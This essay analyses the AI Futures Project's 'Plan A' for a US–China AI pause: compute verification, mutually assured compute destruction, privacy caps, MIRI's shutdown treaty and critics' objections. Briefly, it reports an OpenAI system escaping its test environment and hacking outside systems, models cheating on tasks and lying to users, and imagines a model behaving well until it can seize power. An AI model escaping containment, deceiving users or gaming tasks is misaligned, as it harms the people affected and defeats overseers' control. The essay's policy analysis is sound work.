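Mongolia would need far more electricity to host the data centers. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post, citing the chatbot Grok, put the capacity of the country's power grid at about 2 gigawatts. The reader estimated that the training run for Claude Mythos used about 1 gigawatt. The team replied that builders would put up new power plants alongside the data centers.

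In the scenario, world computing power reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. If a third of this were in Mongolia, and the chips used a hundredth as much electricity as an H100 for the same work, they would still need about 280 gigawatts, or 140 times the capacity of Mongolia's present grid. Mongolia is also landlocked between China and Russia, so most of the equipment would have to pass through one of them. China could delay American construction by holding equipment at the border, without interfering with the data centers themselves.

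### When is it worth building the chips?

Larsen accepts that building so many data centers makes any failure of verification or regulation more harmful. He therefore supports the buildout only if rapid scaling has large benefits, verification is reliable, and mutually assured compute destruction would work.

Good enough verification would certainly help detect cheating, and clear evidence might make a government more willing to act. A reader replying to Forethought's essay believes such verification would solve most of the problems Davidson raises, but a government could be certain that its rival was cheating and still refuse to sacrifice its economy. Larsen's last condition is therefore the hardest to meet, and engineers can't test it in advance.

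The risk from a failure is large even on fairly hopeful assumptions. One defender of the plan estimated that the deal is about as likely as not to collapse or weaken badly before 2040. If that is right, and governments would destroy the data centers in half of those cases, there is a 25 percent chance that the deal fails and the new chips survive.

The United States might also be in a weaker position than before the deal. Davidson notes that Plan A brings China close to American levels of computing power and gives it the best algorithms. If the data centers survived, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today. If both countries destroyed them, China would lose the chips but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology, and could use its industrial strength to rebuild. He fears that a Chinese victory would probably end in a single global dictatorship.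 Even so, he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

Davidson proposes holding back chips and letting software improve slowly. This would make the threat of destruction much less important because, if the deal failed, countries would have to build new data centers before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo says he would be "very happy" with this version, though he prefers his own. The reader who defended verification also thinks software is harder to govern, since someone might discover a method that learns from far less data.

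The same reader asks whether governments should also slow chip production, which would be a compromise between the two plans. If computing power grew only tenfold during the deal, an explosion would be about five times faster than in 2030, by Davidson's rule. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would then take about ten weeks, which would at least give governments time to debate what to do.

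## Does enforcing the pause give governments too much power?

Mutually assured compute destruction would give the United States and China some protection from each other, but it would do little to protect citizens from their own governments. Those governments would have inspection equipment in every large data center just as most of the economy came to run on AI. According to Hamamoto, AIs and robots in the scenario do about 20 percent of all labor, weighted by economic value, in 2032 and about 85 percent in 2035. People would use AI to run companies, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read everything passing through the data centers would know a great deal about what they were doing.

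*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the taps would make mass surveillance technically trivial by giving governments access to AI traffic as plaintext (readable text). It asks readers to imagine a government with physical access to every file on their computers.

That overstates what inspectors would see under the designs described earlier. The operator would keep the data and give them only hashes, and they would check a small random sample in a sealed area. But Cankaya says his system could do more than catch secret training. It could also check that data centers run only approved models, and only for uses that aren't on a blacklist. A government could start by blacklisting bioweapons research and later add political organizing.

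### How much AI use would stay private?

Plan A keeps customers' conversations out of the records that research data centers have to publish. Keeping those conversations from governments requires a separate rule, zero-data retention, under which an AI company doesn't store what users send it. According to the LessWrong post, the scenario caps the computing power that can run under this rule.

A likely reason for the caps is that inspectors can't recheck a calculation once the company has deleted the request, so they would have to rely on other safeguards for those chips. Fully private chips are capped at 100,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what the scenario's secret Chinese project has, so even a government that misused all of them couldn't make much progress quickly.

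| Protection | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of world compute soon after the deal | Share in 2034 | What it would mean for a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-data retention | 100,000 | 0.04 percent | 0.0002 percent | The company stores nothing, but the AI is fairly weak |
| Probabilistic zero-data retention | 100 million | 36 percent | 0.2 percent | The company might store any given conversation |
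| None | 100 billion | Cap exceeds world compute | Cap exceeds world compute | The company can store everything |

The caps are the critic's figures. The shares are those caps as fractions of world compute, which in Hamamoto's account of the scenario is about 280 million H100-equivalents soon after the deal and 60 billion in 2034. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the caps when he replied to the post.

By a rough calculation, the first tier would cover little AI use. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for a large data center works out to about 2,000 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips could produce about 17 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 1,600 words for each person on Earth. That is enough for someone to ask a private question about a medical problem, but not to have an AI run their business all day.

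The middle tier presumably means that companies store a random selection of conversations. If they kept 1 percent, someone who had 100 conversations would have a 63 percent chance of having at least one stored. Random sampling is a good way to catch a training run that needs millions of forbidden calculations, but a single stored conversation could expose a journalist's source.

A reader of the post suggests instead that the company keep a record of a request only if it looks hazardous. Software would warn the user that the company was going to keep the request, and the company would delete the record if the request turned out to be harmless. This could keep most ordinary use private, as long as people trusted whoever defined "hazardous."

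AI companies already face this conflict between privacy and preventing misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses that used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later let companies with zero-data-retention policies keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead.

### Could governments keep the monitoring and drop the privacy?

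The post calls zero-data retention "a completely detachable part of the plan." The United States would have a strong reason to respond if China secretly trained a dangerous AI, but it would lose very little if China read its own citizens' conversations, and it certainly wouldn't sacrifice its data centers over that. The two governments might even prefer a deal that let them both spy on their own citizens.

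One commenter thinks any plan short of a full shutdown has this problem, because negotiators could always choose a similar plan that doesn't limit their governments' power, and they would gain from doing so. The commenter asks why China would agree to Plan A when it could propose the same plan without zero-data retention.

Kokotajlo accepts that the two governments could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version. He answers that they could do the same under the other plans, and that surveillance would probably be worse if the United States raced or tried to sabotage China. He thinks only a full shutdown could plausibly be less frightening. But Plan A would put the inspection equipment in place, so a later government might only have to change the rules for using it.

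Another reader wondered how much would change, since the US government could already, in theory, monitor conversations with closed models and with open models on large cloud services. A reply pointed out that the government currently has to go through the company. It can demand records when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but to get anything else it would have to lie to a third party. Direct access to the hardware would remove that obstacle, so whether the government gets that access seems like the most important detail to get right. If operators keep the data and release only random samples into a sealed area, the government still has to ask someone for a particular person's conversations.

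Competition might help too. Under a shared ceiling, companies couldn't attract customers with much smarter models, so one reader expects them to compete on privacy. European governments that wanted to use the same AI for state secrets would also have reason to check that the others weren't spying on it. The post's author doubts that foreigners would get access to such a secure service. Alexander is also skeptical about foreign alternatives, because companies abroad generally comply when the US government tells them to block American users.

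### The constitutional objection

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam argues that Plan A's restrictions violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments." The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches. Plan A would stop companies from publishing the weights of new advanced models and force them to publish their research. It would also involve collecting evidence about how everybody uses AI, including people who aren't suspected of anything.

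American courts might still allow much of this. They have often protected records that people hand to a company less than papers kept at home, and Naam himself appeals to the spirit of the amendments. He accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but says much of the 20th century shows where such proposals can lead. He supports outside audits of AI companies and wants power to stay divided among private actors and governments.

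Mowshowitz replies that America already violates the spirit of both amendments more seriously, and for worse reasons. His examples include income tax reporting, the war on drugs and the response to COVID-19, none of which turned the country into an authoritarian state. He also asks whether people would prefer the restrictions in Plan A or those that would follow if unrestricted AI led to another pandemic.

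His examples show that a free country can survive a lot of intrusive regulation. But none of them gave the government access to records of so much of people's work and private thinking, so they don't show that this regulation would be safe. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A "raises obvious dangers" by expanding and centralizing government power.

### Would people still own powerful computers?

Alexander defends the chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing them to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies must keep the drugs secure, and each sale goes into a database. These rules annoy doctors and patients, but they haven't created a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from an average level of regulation into the most heavily regulated 5 percent of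 industries, and raise prices by perhaps a few percent.

Most of this burden would fall on large companies. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government couldn't do secretly. Plan A therefore leaves consumer hardware alone unless production is on course to reach about twice its current level. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, or earlier if AI caused an economic boom.

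Governments could then limit the number of ordinary chips and let manufacturers trade permits, or require new chip designs that can't train AI. Alexander says buyers might pay a tax but wouldn't need a license.

Designing such chips could be difficult. AI and computer graphics both involve multiplying large grids of numbers, so making a chip bad at one could make it worse at the other. A chip could instead be designed to detect and block AI training, but then it would have to monitor what its owner was running. The performance gap between specialized AI chips and home computers makes these restrictions unnecessary today, but a long pause would give people a reason to close that gap.

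The restrictions would probably become more intrusive the longer the deal lasted. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. That is a reason to worry about a second pause with no fixed end.

Alexander also argues that Americans already accept similar controls. By his account, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that made chipmakers verify their customers' identities and vouch for the security of the sites where the chips ended up. OpenAI already monitors conversations. About a dozen of its employees debated whether to report a user's ChatGPT conversations to the police months before that user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police.

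Alexander says that adopting Plan A is the only way to end this kind of monitoring, because it calls for zero data retention. But if the critic is right about the caps, most AI use wouldn't have that protection. Full protection would also have a drawback in cases like this one, since OpenAI's employees would have had no stored conversations to review.

#### Losing open-weight models

Alexander considers the ban on new open-weight models a real loss of freedom, though possibly a small one. A leading open model costs more than $100 million to train today. If that cost reached $10 billion by 2030, companies might stop giving such models away even without a ban.

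The LessWrong post also says that open models probably won't remain available throughout an intelligence explosion, but that there is no reason to give up on them. Open models let a medium-sized company run AI on its own servers, and let consumers buy access from businesses that specialize in privacy. The post compares them to strong encryption, which helps even people who don't use it, because if enough others do, anyone who starts to fear the government can switch to it without looking suspicious.

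Kokotajlo thinks Plan A could work without the ban. He said it would also work with much more zero-data retention, but didn't specify how much. When a reader objected that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, the team agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that biological defenses built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Dropping the ban would therefore protect privacy but increase the risk of biological attack, which many governments would refuse to accept.

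### Who would hold the most power?

Plan A's defenders argue that the present course is much more likely than the plan to end with one company or government controlling everything. Alexander contrasts today's race, which he describes as one or two countries with about three big laboratories each, with a world in which 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries have roughly equal AI. He says the team forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread across three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

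If the deal worked, several countries would have frontier AI, which would make a global dictatorship much harder to establish. It would do less to protect people from surveillance by their own governments. A person in China would still live under the Chinese government, no matter how many other countries had frontier AI.

Governments would gain economic power too. They would issue permits for chips and robots and use the fees to fund the citizen's dividend. According to Hamamoto, the employment rate in the scenario falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038, so most American adults would have no job and would depend on a large income from the government. Automation could cause the same dependence without a pause, but Plan A would give the government control of both the permits and the payments.

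Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that under the plan a "cadre of elites" limits research and creates "state-administered scarcity rents." The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the deal creates no global central planner and that the public could see the evidence behind any ban.

Open research would help people challenge an unjustified ban or find a model's hidden loyalty to a president. But it wouldn't expose an intelligence agency secretly reading conversations, because conversations aren't included in the public records.

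Having multiple AI companies might not be a lasting safeguard either. A reader of the launch post thinks the US government would take over the companies, using laws such as the Defense Production Act. The reader doubts that officials would let private companies control superintelligence if they believed it was as dangerous as Plan A assumes.

Buterin thinks critics give too little attention to the differences between kinds of "pause buttons." Mutually assured compute destruction would let any one of two to five actors shut down advanced computing for everyone. He prefers this to a system in which a few actors could cut off people they disliked and exempt themselves. A government that triggered a shutdown for everyone would lose its own advanced computing too, so it would have less reason to do so against a weak opponent. Kokotajlo's shutdown codes are less like the system Buterin prefers,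 because a country could switch off its rival's new chips and keep its own running until the rival retaliated.

### Does the answer depend on how near superintelligence is?

Much of the disagreement over government power depends on how people expect AI to develop. Buterin says he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He isn't sure which to expect. Mowshowitz observes that people who equate controls on computing power with dictatorship mostly don't expect superintelligence soon. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very fast progress, a risk of losing control, and AI that might want to cause harm.

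Krier thinks people's reactions depend less on how powerful they expect AI to become than on whether they most fear AI systems, companies or governments. The two explanations are compatible. Someone could expect superintelligence within five years and still think a government with access to everyone's AI use is the greatest danger.

Alexander tells people who are unsure about the timing that nobody expects the main restrictions to begin before 2028 or 2029, when the danger should be clearer. That reasonably answers the objection about acting too early, but it doesn't address what governments would do with the equipment afterward.

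Whether the privacy rules would hold matters even if powerful AI is far off, and it matters more if it is near. At OpenAI, it took about a dozen people to debate one user's conversations, but a government with millions of expert-level AIs could assign one to every person it found interesting. A privacy regulator or court could act as the third party in Cankaya's sealed inspection areas, so that no conversation left without its agreement. This would make secret misuse harder where courts are independent, but offer very little protection where they aren't.

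## Would a full shutdown, or no pause at all, be better?

Plan A would give governments new powers and lead to vast numbers of chips worldwide that governments might have to destroy. The case for it therefore depends on the alternatives being worse, and *AI 2040: Plan A* considers four of them.

Under Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese and other rival projects to gain time for safety work. It could start without anybody's agreement. But China could sabotage American projects in return, and without inspectors neither government would know how much time its attacks had gained.

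Under Plan C, American companies "burn the lead" by staying ahead for as long as they can, then slowing down and using their advantage to work on safety. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* likens this to the events of *AI 2027* with a bit more awareness of the danger. The size of the lead limits how much the plan can achieve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Kokotajlo doubts that researchers could solve alignment in three months, and six months doesn't seem much better.

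Plan D is to race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the United States was doing this before Claude Mythos appeared and mostly still is.

Plan S shuts down frontier AI development everywhere, with no date for starting again. "AI 2040: Plan A" is sympathetic to this option but argues that it would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

The choice depends largely on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If a few months of careful work would be sufficient, Plan C might be enough. If the work would take five or ten years, governments need something like Plan A. If it would take several decades, only a shutdown that lasted that long would allow enough time.

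### Why the authors reject a shutdown

AI 2040: Plan A expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so, and a new race to begin. It favors using a deal to make progress on safety before the deal ends.

The longer a full shutdown lasted, the more it would also help anyone who cheated. Legal AI would stand still, so a secret project could eventually overtake it even with slow progress. Under Plan A, the legal industry keeps growing and leaves a secret project further behind.

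Better technology would make cheating easier too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years and about 59,000 in ten. Governments could slow this trend by restricting research, but in *Introducing Plan A* Alexander expects it to become a pressing problem within a few decades.

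"AI 2040: Plan A" gives a test for choosing between the two plans. Plan S is better if the deal would be stable and building more capable AI early in it would either add little to safety or be too dangerous. Plan A is better if the deal would be unstable and more capable AI would be both helpful and safe to build.

The test doesn't settle the mixed cases. If the deal is unstable and expert-level AI is also too dangerous to build, there is no good option, because a shutdown ends too soon and Plan A builds something that people can't control.

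AI 2040: Plan A says the best versions of Plan S would stop AI development, give the world several years to plan, and then resume development. Those versions are much like Plan A with a longer first pause.

### How long do treaties last?

*Plan A*'s main precedent is the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and, in the plan's words, "fell apart after thirty years." The dates roughly support this. START I took effect in 1994, and its successor, New START, expired on February 5, 2026, according to *Nukes Without Limits?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. But there was a gap of more than a year between the two treaties, and Russia suspended its participation in New START three years before it expired.

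Earlier arms control agreements were patchier. SALT I, signed in 1972, was meant to last only five years, and the United States never ratified SALT II, as Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* recounts. Both sides still largely kept to SALT II's limits until 1986. Rivals can evidently keep restraining themselves without a treaty in force, but an AI deal would also need working inspections.

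The Iran nuclear deal is the authors' gloomier example. Alexander says it lasted barely two years, which is about right for the time from January 2016, when it took effect, to May 2018, when the United States withdrew. Iran kept to its main limits for about another year. Better verification wouldn't have saved the deal, because it broke down over a new American president's dislike of it, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

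New START had a different weakness, which was that it covered only the US and Russia. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) explains that the US government was reluctant to extend the treaty without including China, whose arsenal had more than doubled in five years to about 600 warheads. A US–China AI deal could lose support in the same way if a third country caught up.

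The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more encouraging precedent. It took effect in 1970, its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it now has 191 parties. The authors' examples therefore make treaties look more fragile than a wider selection would. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons. A nonproliferation treaty can still be worth having after four such failures, but Scher and colleagues believe that the world couldn't survive even one failure with superintelligence.

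These precedents are more encouraging for Plan A than for a shutdown, because Plan A's deal needs to last only about a decade. One defender gives that deal an even chance of surviving that long. If a shutdown had the same chance in each decade, it would have a 25 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5 percent chance of lasting 30. But a failed shutdown might do less damage than a failed Plan A, because it wouldn't have built up the stock of chips that worries Davidson.

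### What would a shutdown treaty say?

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Their paper includes a full draft treaty, the most detailed proposal for a shutdown so far. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits in an emergency, but either country could veto its decisions.

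The draft limits training by the total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned. This is less than developers used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and can use only methods on an approved list.
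- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone can train a model without permission.

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the top limit in mid-2025, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could allow larger training runs for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips running at half their maximum speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with the largest legal unmonitored cluster could therefore train a banned model, but only very slowly.

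That protection would disappear if algorithms kept improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same 16 chips could match the two-year run in three days. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

#### Banning research

Countries would have to stop research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also stop work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Publishing, teaching or funding banned research would be illegal. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

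The coalition would check this by interviewing AI researchers, following where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and guess that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions know the basics, so watching the staff of today's companies wouldn't prevent a breakthrough by an outsider with modest hardware.

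Secrecy has a precedent in American nuclear law, which restricts some information about weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have decided after the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A ban on AI research would affect far more people and would probably force a ruling.

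Like Plan A, the draft has the United States and China locate the world's chips, track new ones from the factory and check that data centers are running old models. The two plans differ most on how to use the time this gains.

| | Plan A | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| New AI models | Rise to the level of top experts by 2035 | Stay below a fixed amount of training |
| Research on training methods | Companies publish it | Governments ban or control it |
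| World computing power | Grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 | Grows modestly, and governments may cap chip production |
| Chips that owners must declare | About 2,800 H100-equivalents or more per company, after the first year | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster |
| Response to a violation | Both sides lose their new data centers | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
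| End of the restrictions | When people trust expert-level AIs, in 2040 in the scenario | No date |

Conditions for ending the MIRI halt might include years of proven success in alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research. They thought in 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. METR's recent estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's progress makes that less safe to assume. If existing models can do useful research, inspectors also have to check what people ask the models to do, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. Plan A's first pause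 has the same problem, since it also leaves existing models running.

### Could Plan A lead to a shutdown?

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks that probably nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but that people would be more likely to push on than to accept this. Still, Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance of working.

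Soares disagrees with Plan A about whether AIs that people don't fully trust can do trustworthy alignment research. Scher and colleagues write that early AIs might be too weak to solve the alignment problem, and that more capable ones would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Either the AIs would have to be aligned already, or people would have to get good work out of misaligned ones, which is what Plan A bets on at first.

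Switching from Plan A to a full shutdown would get harder over time. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, most Americans are coming to depend on payments funded by AI. If researchers then reported that alignment wasn't working, a shutdown would threaten those payments. Going from a shutdown to Plan A would be easier, because governments would only have to relax the rules. This is a good argument for starting with a long pause if leaders are unsure which plan is right, provided they think the deal would survive it.

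#### Dismantling the chip industry

One commenter on the launch post asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A wouldn't go further and dismantle the chip supply chain. They could destroy many existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them, and break up the teams that know how to build more. If the agreement failed, nobody could resume the race without first rebuilding the industry. New factories would also be easier to detect than new algorithms.

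Kokotajlo replied that a full shutdown might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried about a secret project with about 100,000 chips. Such a project would give its owner little advantage under Plan A, but might give it a large one if the world had destroyed its other chips. He imagined a 2040 in which negotiations over restarting AI are still dragging on, while the secret project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

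Under a crude rule of thumb, the scenario's secret project would need 14 years to do one year of work. Under the same rule, a project with 100,000 chips would need about 50 years, with a range of about 15 to 90. That makes his example look pessimistic, though the rule is too simple to settle the matter. The chips would also wear out, and there would be no factories to make replacements.

Scher and colleagues considered a similar step and decided against it. They agree that without chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But they think inspectors can track chips well enough that the world doesn't have to give up the benefits of today's AI. So the choice between their draft and dismantling the industry depends mostly on how well verification works.

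Some readers of the launch post would use a long shutdown to make people more intelligent, so that humans could do the alignment research themselves. One of them thinks genetic engineering of embryos is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. The resulting children would then need 20 years or more to grow up and train as researchers, so the shutdown would have to last longer than the START treaties.

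### The case against any pause

#### Superintelligence may not be near, or so powerful

Timothy B. Lee objects that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be nearly omnipotent. He finds the question hard to discuss because each side is baffled by the other's intuition and half suspects the other isn't serious.

A reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* who helps businesses adopt AI says that legal liability, purchasing rules, undocumented know-how and inertia slow companies down. The reader says that more capable models have so far increased the demand for people to install them. AI had reached only 16 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. New companies built around AI could replace the old ones, but the reader expects that to take decades.

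These obstacles are a good reason to doubt the scenario's growth rates. They would do less to slow an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a few AI companies that are eager to use their own models. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research at these companies. It remains unclear how much a superintelligence could do once it had to deal with the outside world.

Ramez Naam doubts that the explosion would happen at all. He argues that each improvement in AI takes much more effort than the last, so software alone probably couldn't produce runaway progress. Mowshowitz answers that the scenario doesn't rely on software alone, since the number of chips keeps increasing too. Measurement could help settle their disagreement, because if Naam is right, the acceleration METR found should fade as the easy improvements run out.

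Someone who expects slow progress can still support some kinds of pause. Another reader suggests that a temporary halt could be worthwhile just to stop companies from releasing models that enable mass cyberattacks before countries have agreed on rules.

#### Safety may improve along with capability

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if AI development had paused in 2023. He says safety research has progressed a lot alongside capability, and he expects this to continue because customers want products that behave well and follow instructions. He doesn't want governments to give up property rights and grant new institutions a lot of power just to gain time to think.

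His question is a strong objection to stopping early, because researchers in 2023 would have had to guess how a model three years more advanced would behave. It is weaker against Plan A's second pause, when researchers would have expert-level AIs to study. But it would apply again at the next step, because they would still be preparing for a superintelligence that nobody had built.

The argument about markets depends on whether customers can notice the failures that matter. A company loses business if its model ignores instructions, so it has a reason to fix that. But a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power would still sell until then. The harm would also fall on everyone, including people who never bought the company's products.

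Even visible faults have been hard to remove. Scher and colleagues point out that in 2025, models still cheated on tasks and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts, and that outsiders could get around the models' safeguards fairly easily. This suggests that commercial pressure hasn't been enough to solve even the easier problems quickly, though alignment may still be improving.

#### Institutions may matter more than a pause

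Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it affects the world will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

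Buterin favors similar work, including better cybersecurity, protection against pandemics and secure food supplies, because it would help whether or not superintelligence is near. A government could start on all of this without China's agreement and would lose little if the forecasts proved wrong.

Mowshowitz supports the work but doesn't think it would be enough against superintelligence. One reason it might not be, according to Scher and colleagues, is that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, are much cheaper to attack with than to defend against. Even where defense eventually wins, attackers could have the advantage at first. For example, AI might be able to break into power grids before anyone had used it to secure them.

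Resilience is most promising if AI's effects arrive slowly enough for hospitals, utilities and governments to prepare. If they would otherwise arrive too quickly, a pause would give those institutions the time they need, so resilience and a pause work well together.

#### America may need to secure its lead first

In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues for securing America's lead over China before anything else. Scher and colleagues classify an earlier essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a proposal to race ahead while slowing opponents down. But they also quote him as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization."

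Someone with that estimate could reasonably prefer racing to an equal deal with China. In the simple bargaining model described earlier, if Washington put the risk of disaster at 20 percent and was confident of winning, it would demand about three-quarters of the control over the future. "AI 2040: Plan A" considers a race much more dangerous than that.

A bigger lead could also make safety work easier. If America were two years ahead instead of about seven months, its companies could slow down for much longer under Plan C. But China has stayed within months of the frontier since 2023 despite American chip controls, so the lead might not grow before AI became dangerous. The leading company would also have to be willing to stop and use its lead for safety work.

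The US could try to stay ahead and still seek a deal, keeping its chip controls while offering China an agreement. In *AI 2040*, China signs largely because it is losing, and the authors think a treaty would be harder to reach if the US lost its lead. The two strategies conflict only when American leaders have to choose between signing and trying to win.

### Agreeing now on what would change people's minds

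Much of this disagreement is about the future, so Buterin's proposal to choose in advance which events would trigger a slowdown could help settle it. The events would have to happen within a set time, and whichever side proved right would have a stronger claim to public support.

The choice of events would matter a great deal. One of Buterin's examples is unemployment above 25 percent. In the branch of *AI 2040* where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in 2031, and AI does only about 20 percent of labor in 2032. If that branch is at all realistic, governments waiting for mass unemployment would act too late. His other examples, a super-pandemic and killer robots, might also come too late, or happen for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence.

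The speed of AI research would be a better trigger. In the racing branch, AI automates coding about a year before superintelligence, and research is by then going five times as fast as today. Governments could agree to start a pause when outside evaluators measured, say, a threefold speed-up. Naam and others who expect diminishing returns should be willing to accept this, since they doubt research will ever accelerate that much.

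Mowshowitz doubts that people would keep such a promise. A law would be harder to ignore, especially if it required companies to let evaluators measure the speed of their research and made a pause automatic unless legislators voted against it. Congress could pass such a law for American companies without waiting for China, but unless China adopted the same trigger, the United States would be committing to pause alone.

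## How likely is such a deal, and how ready is the world for it?

*AI 2040: Plan A* treats adoption by governments as unlikely. Its estimates of the chance that something like Plan A happens range from 3 to 15 percent. If the deal did begin, the paper puts the chance that it would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Together, these figures imply roughly a 2 to 8 percent chance that the deal starts and is still largely intact a decade later.

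Both figures are judgments, since there are no past AI treaties to base them on. The closest evidence for the second figure comes from arms control, which has a mixed record, and from the team's tabletop games, where a new administration lifted the restrictions about two times in ten.

A 48 percent risk over ten years is about 6 percent a year if it stays constant, but it would probably be higher at first. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, expects AI to help little with enforcing the deal when enforcement has to start, and much more later. A deal signed in 2029 would also face an American presidential election in 2032, before most of that help arrived.

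When Kokotajlo discussed the plan with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, on August 3, 2026, the host said he had raised his odds for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his odds for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo didn't dispute this. The change followed an incident in July in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face.

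His original 15 percent was at the top of the team's range, so he was already among the most optimistic about a deal. The incident evidently lowered his confidence in the race much more than it raised his confidence in a deal, since Plan D lost ten percentage points and Plan A gained only three. The remaining seven points must have gone to other outcomes, such as a brief American slowdown, sabotage of Chinese projects or a full shutdown.

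Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized an interview recorded a week earlier, give the authors' range as 5 to 20 percent for "Plan A (or something like it)". The July incident may explain the higher numbers, or the authors may have been counting looser versions of the deal. Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well, but overall he thinks they won't solve it in time.

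A plan with such low odds can still be worth writing. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Preparation therefore matters more than the odds of a deal today, because a crisis could change the politics in weeks, while working inspection equipment would take longer to develop.

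### The deadline has moved closer

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when he started writing *AI 2027*, 2028 by the time he published it, 2030 in late 2025, and about 2028 again by August 2026. He told Lawfare that the change would probably come by 2030, but probably not by the end of 2027. By his reckoning, the scenario's default date of 2030 is fairly late.

In November, Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecast for an AI that surpasses human researchers to 2027. In the scenario, that milestone arrives in mid-2030, about a year after the United States and China agree to the deal. If the whole schedule shifted earlier by the same amount, the two governments would have to agree in 2026.

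The forecasts have moved by three years in one direction and then back, so they are a weak basis for choosing a date. This is a problem for a plan that needs several years of preparation, because a government that waits for forecasters to agree could easily start too late.

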